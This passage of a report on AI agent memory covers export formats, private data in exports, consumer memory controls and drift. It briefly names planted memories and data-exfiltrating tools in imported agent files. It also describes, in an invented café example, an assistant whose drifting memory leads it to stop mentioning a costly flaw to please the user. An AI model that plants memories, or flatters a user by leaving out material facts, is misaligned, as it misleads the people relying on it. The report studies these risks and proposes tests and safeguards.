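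Two copies of an agent on the same model will still differ from one run to the next, because models usually choose each word partly at random. Setting the randomness to zero helps, but Zheng and colleagues point out that small rounding differences in the hardware can still lead to different text. Once one reply differs, the two copies have different conversations and write different memories.

A workable standard is that a copied agent should show each behavior about as often as the original does. If the original skips a quote in 2% of test orders, the copy should skip it in about 2%. Checking this takes as many runs as any other regression test, which means hundreds of runs for a rare mistake.

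Tools and data cause more obvious failures. The purchasing agent's copy would have the code for placing orders but no password for the suppliers' sites, so it couldn't buy anything until someone added one. The old code may also fail if a supplier has changed its order form since the export. Prices and stock levels will have changed in any case.

The file records the agent's configuration on a given day, which is valuable to an investigator, but "the exact same agent" is too strong a description of that record.

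### Proposals for a common format

Agent File comes from one company, Letta. Letta's documentation says other agent software could "theoretically" load it after converting the contents, though some parts have no equivalent elsewhere.

van Bussel (2026), in *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)*, proposes a neutral standard. It has two kinds of file that matter here. An agent definition contains the agent's goal, instructions, tools and limits, plus settings for its memory, such as which database to use and how long to keep entries. The contents of memory go into a separate Agent State file, together with the conversation and any unfinished tool calls. Embeddings stay out of it, and the receiving software computes them again.

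AAIF treats the model and tools as preferences, so the receiving software may substitute equivalents and the imported agent need not be identical to the original. If the new model has a smaller context window, the software drops the oldest part of the conversation.

It is stricter about limits. Software that imports an agent must enforce the definition's constraints, and silently dropping one violates the standard. But another rule could weaken this. A definition's author can list features the agent requires, including human approval, and choose a safety level. At the two higher levels, software that lacks a required feature must refuse to import the agent. At the level called "standard", it imports the agent with a warning and switches off anything that depends on the missing feature. Priya's purchasing agent could arrive on a new platform with nobody approving its orders, unless she had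 picked a higher level or someone read the warning.

The format also makes copies hard to tell apart. It requires an agent to keep the same identifier for life, even when it is imported elsewhere. Two forks on different platforms would therefore have the same identifier, and a reviewer who found it in a shared memory store would need other records to work out which fork had written there.

There is little sign that anyone has adopted AAIF. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. No working group backs van Bussel's draft, which expires on 27 December 2026 unless someone updates it. It lists no outside company that uses the format, and software makers certify their own compliance. According to the draft, its editors searched for an existing portable format for defining agents and found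 none, although Letta had launched Agent File more than a year earlier. A related draft on storing agents' saved state expired in June 2026 without a working group adopting it.

Smaller proposals standardise only the agent's memory. *Agent memory as a file format* describes a zip archive of Markdown pages with an optional search index. *memfmt* also uses Markdown, with one subject per file and links between them, and leaves comparison and rollback to git. Neither has shown wide use so far. They may not need wide adoption, because a folder of plain text is readable without special software, and MemFS and Anthropic's memory stores already present memory to the agent as text files. The text is easier to move than permissions, tools and approval rules, which differ between formats.

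### Private data and secrets in exports

An Agent File contains the complete message history, so anyone who receives it can read what people told the agent. In an office, this might include suppliers' confidential prices or a complaint about a colleague. Its memory blocks often describe the user as well.

Blanking the stored secrets removes only those the software can identify. The export still includes any password a user pasted into the chat and any key a developer wrote directly into a tool's source code. AAIF forbids secrets anywhere in a definition and requires encryption when an Agent State file moves between platforms, but a password in the middle of a sentence is hard for any program to recognise.

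The risk is greatest when people publish their agents. Letta invites developers to use a public repository to contribute agents they have taught and refined over weeks. Anyone contributing an agent should start from a fork with the conversations removed, read the remaining memory, and search the tools' code for keys.

Exported files also keep data that is later deleted from the store. If a former employee asks the office to erase her home address, Priya can redact it from the version history, but last year's baseline file will still contain it. An office that exports baselines to catch drift therefore needs a list of where the files are and a date for destroying each one.

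Importing a stranger's file can bring in planted memories and tools that send data elsewhere. Van Bussel says receiving software should treat the addresses of imported tools as untrusted and check a digital signature on agents from third parties. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but someone still has to read the memory before the agent uses it.

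## Memory controls in consumer chat assistants

Agent File and its competitors are tools for developers. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the ordinary app have only the settings the company provides, and they usually review the memory alone. Most of the entries they review are about themselves.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues presented *Memory Sandbox*, an early research prototype for editable memory. It displayed a chat assistant's memory as separate objects that people could view, edit, summarise and share between conversations. By late 2026 all three assistants let users view and edit memory, but the settings page doesn't show everything they draw on.

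### Saved entries and inferred memory

A saved entry is text the software stores separately, such as "Priya is vegetarian". Inferred memory is what the assistant works out from old chats, files or connected apps, and the settings page may not list it.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, some users can choose between an older list of individual memories and "improved memory", which continually updates a broader summary. Users can read and correct the summary, but it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that the app doesn't display individually. A Sources label sometimes appears below an answer and shows what ChatGPT used, such as an old chat or email. This list can also be incomplete, so a user could read everything on the settings page and still not know what shaped an answer.

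Claude's saved memory is easier to inspect. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that the settings page lists everything Claude remembers, divided into topics that users can open, edit or delete. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats. These aren't in that list, but each search appears in the conversation with links to the chats it used.

Gemini's controls were the weakest until recently. In March 2026, Google told users who wanted to remove a detail that came from a connected app to delete every chat that mentioned it and disconnect the app. In November, Google introduced a Memory summary, a page that sorts details into categories such as work, relationships and interests, and lets users edit or remove them (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). Before that, users could ask Gemini what it remembered, but Ellis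 (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, calls the answers inconsistent and sometimes incomplete. Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the US, though Keverenge and Ellis both reported that it worked on free accounts elsewhere.

Companies also add and remove these controls over time. An older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, describes a list of what a user has asked Gemini to remember, with buttons to edit and delete each item. Oberoi reported in October 2026, in *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*, that Google was working on a list of this kind, which didn't fully work yet.

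### Why a deleted detail can come back

Deleting a memory entry leaves the original conversation in place. To remove a saved memory completely from ChatGPT, a user has to delete both the entry and the original chat, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for the same information. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT refer to a detail less often. Suppose ChatGPT inferred from Priya's complaint about a late delivery that she prefers speed. If she deleted the entry but kept the chat, ChatGPT could make the same inference again.

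When a user deletes a chat with Claude, the memory entries that came from it remain. Claude also offers a full reset, which permanently erases all memories, including those for individual projects. Pausing memory is safer for someone who only wants to see how Claude behaves without it.

Ellis tried a single deletion in Gemini by typing "Remove the fact that I have two cats." Gemini could then no longer answer how many cats Ellis had, but it retained the fact that Ellis had changed something in the summary about cats.

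### Seeing what changed since a given date

Suppose Priya wants to know which memories her assistant has added, dropped or reworded since 1 September. The table shows how much of this each product's controls would let her find out.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What settings show | A summary or a list of saved memories | All saved memory, by topic | A summary, by category |
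| Correct or delete a detail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switch memory off | For the account or a temporary chat | For the account or one chat | For the account or one chat |
| Export | Copied text or a data export | Copied text or a data export | Copied text |
| Import from a rival | No tool on its memory help page | Pasted text | Pasted text and chat archives |
| Earlier versions | Saved memories only, on some plans | None on its help page | A list of past changes |
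| Changes since a date | Partly, for saved memories | Only with a copy saved earlier | Possibly, for the summary |

ChatGPT has version history for saved memories, but not on every plan or platform. According to the how-to site fone.tips, users can view the history and restore an earlier version on the web. OpenAI's help page describes no version history for the summary, although the summary is the part that updates continually.

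Gemini comes closest to answering Priya's question. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* (2026) mentions a "Memory history" view of past changes, and Keverenge also describes a history. Neither article makes clear whether the history includes the model's automatic updates or only the user's corrections, which would not help Priya detect drift. Neither article mentions a way to restore an old version.

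Anthropic's memory stores for developers save a version at every change, but its help page for the Claude app describes no version history. On the Enterprise plan, an audit log records when an owner switches memory on or off for the organisation, but not members' edits. Owners can't view or edit members' individual entries in the app, but standard exports of conversation history include those entries. A company that kept dated exports could compare them to find changes, though employees would lose some privacy.

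Priya can make her own baseline by copying the text of every topic into a file on 1 September, then compare it with the current text later. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* also suggests asking Claude to write out its memories word for word. Copying from the settings page is safer, because the model could leave something out of a chat reply. Comparing copies works less well for ChatGPT and Gemini, where the model may reword the summary between copies.

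Claude users needed such a baseline in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic moved them from a daily summary of their chats to the current topics. Anthropic told anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something to export the old memory and paste the missing part back in. The export option ended on 9 September, so users had to find any gaps themselves by then, by comparing two differently organised texts.

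### Moving memory to a rival

Claude and Gemini both import memory through a prompt. The user pastes the prompt into the old assistant, which replies with what it remembers, and then pastes that reply into the new one. Anthropic's prompt asks for the user's own words where possible and the date of each entry if available. Gemini puts the pasted text into a new chat and learns from it, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Gemini also accepts whole chat histories as zip files of up to 5 gigabytes.

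The import can't be more complete than the old assistant's reply. Claude then extracts what it treats as key information from that reply and may leave out personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic warns that imports don't always succeed. The import can also lose the source of each entry. If ChatGPT wrongly inferred from a joke that Priya hates meetings, Claude would receive this as a statement Priya pasted in herself.

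### Memories that users didn't ask for

Most saved memories in consumer chat assistants are probably created without a request from the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had obtained it under the European Union's privacy law and donated it. A search of their chats for messages to the tool that writes saved memories found 2,050 entries from 65 users. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a request to remember, save or forget something, and only 25 of the 80 users had ever made such a request.

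The researchers identified requests by searching for trigger words, and the examples they list are English. Since 48 of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, the search may have missed some requests. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates.

That second paper argues that its figure contradicts OpenAI's assurance that users are in control of what ChatGPT remembers. This is a little unfair because, as Dash and colleagues acknowledge, OpenAI's documentation also explained that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. The figure better supports the claim that users' control mostly consists of correcting what ChatGPT has already saved.

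Psychological information, such as a person's fear of failure when making career decisions, appeared in 52% of the entries. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. The other 16%, or about 330 entries, may still be true, but often only the user could say.

The study gives an indirect hint about whether people could predict what ChatGPT will store. The researchers gave three open models examples of real memories and had them imitate ChatGPT's choices, but the results were only about 60% semantically similar to the real entries. A user without those examples might do worse, although people know which parts of a conversation matter to them. Similarity scores are also a crude measure, as the failures with negation and numbers showed.

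The donated chats also can't show how often people open the memory settings. Evidence from other products suggests that many people seldom check. Most of the developers interviewed for MemoSync rarely inspected individual entries, and few Habermolt users ever revised their agents' opinions. Neither group was using a general chat assistant for personal matters, so the comparison is loose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could answer this much better by publishing the share of users who open the memory page each month and the share who change anything there.

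Dash and colleagues propose warning users earlier. Their tool, Attribution Shield, predicts which sensitive memories a message might produce and suggests a rewording before the user sends it. In their tests, over 94% of the reworded messages prevented the sensitive inference while keeping the original purpose. This would help someone who doesn't want ChatGPT to remember an illness, but not someone whose stored preferences slowly change.

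### A proposal to regulate the interface

Companies can remove memory controls or make them hard to find. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators set requirements for what users of AI agents can see and do on screen. Its precedents include laws that require a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails and rules that make websites usable for disabled people. An interface requirement can also force changes to the underlying software, since an edit button is useless unless the software can edit memory.

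The researchers examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that regulators could require. One is memory that users can inspect, modify, delete and add to. They argue that an agent with information its user can't see puts the user in a weak position, and that people need a way to correct false inferences. Access should also be easy to find. To stop developers from burying it in a menu, they suggest a rule about the number of clicks. (The paper calls this a minimum number, but the purpose requires a maximum.)

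Requiring memory controls to be within three clicks of the settings menu would not change ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. ChatGPT's controls are under Settings > Personalization > Memory, Gemini's are under Settings > Personal Intelligence > Memory summary, and Claude's are under Settings > Your Claude > Manage. A requirement that users can inspect the whole memory would be more demanding, because ChatGPT's summary is incomplete by design.

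The proposal also doesn't ask for a history of changes. A product could let users read and edit every current entry without letting them see how an entry had changed over time. Feng and colleagues recommend that regulators start with features that companies have little commercial reason to provide. By that standard, regulators may have more reason to require version history than editing, which all three companies already offer.

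They also call for tests of how such rules affect real users, because interface regulation can backfire. They note that people may become complacent or distracted when a different feature makes them watch an agent during sensitive work. The same could happen with a memory page.

### When the user likes the drift

There is a good case for letting users control a personal assistant's memory, because no outside reviewer has both a user's knowledge of whether an entry about them is true and their right to decide what happens to it. Users also may not want anyone at the company to read their entries. When a user corrects a topic in Claude's memory, the correction applies to every later conversation.

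One objection to memory controls is that they make users responsible for checking and correcting stored memories, which users will rarely do. If the assistant acts on a false entry, the company can reply that the user could have deleted it, but a user with an edit button may still not know there is anything to edit.

Companies could instead show users the changes. Anthropic already does this for sensitive topics such as health and religion. Claude doesn't store these unless the user opts in, and then a notice appears each time it saves one. Versions of the mobile app too old to show the notice don't save the item. A similar notice could appear whenever an assistant changes an entry about how it should treat the user. The 65 people with saved memories in the study by Dash and colleagues averaged about 32 entries. All participants had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days, so they gained at most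 two or three entries a week on average, few enough to show without much interruption. Improved memory, which updates continually, would need a periodic summary of changes instead.

A notice is less useful if the user is pleased with the change. Suppose Priya is planning to open a café, and her assistant's memory develops like this:

```
Jan  Wants frank criticism of her café plan.
Mar  Prefers constructive feedback on her café plan.
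Jun  Finds criticism discouraging; be supportive.
Sep  Is committed to the café; help her make it happen.
```

Each version could follow from something Priya said. By September the assistant may no longer mention that the rent is too high for the expected sales. At the office, she has a reason to object when the purchasing agent's limits loosen, because she loses money. At home she enjoys the encouragement and may not see the cost until she has signed a lease. Dash and colleagues warn that assistants that keep adapting to a person's beliefs could trap them in a filter bubble, where they seldom meet other views. The researchers didn't measure this, and the café example is invented, so it is unclear how often memory causes this drift.

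If Priya wants criticism in gentle words, the assistant should comply. An adult may choose an encouraging assistant, and a company that overruled her choice of tone would be patronising. But if the assistant leaves out the problem with the rent, she lacks information she needs to decide whether she wants encouragement. She may never have chosen the omission, even if she approved every edit.

ChatGPT lets users choose, before starting a temporary chat, whether it will use their existing memories. Priya could use this to run a rough test, pasting in her plan and asking for its biggest weakness several times with memory and several times without. If the rent comes up only without memory, her memories may be keeping it out of the other answers, an effect she couldn't find by reading the entries. The unpersonalised option also switches off her custom instructions and plugins, so she would have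 to rule those out as the cause.

But someone who likes the answers has little reason to try this. Feng and colleagues want independent evaluators to check that interface controls work, and the same evaluators could also test how the assistants behave. They could give an assistant a flawed business plan with the January memory, then with the September one, and count how often it mentions the flaw with each. Invented users would be enough, so the evaluators wouldn't need to read real memories.
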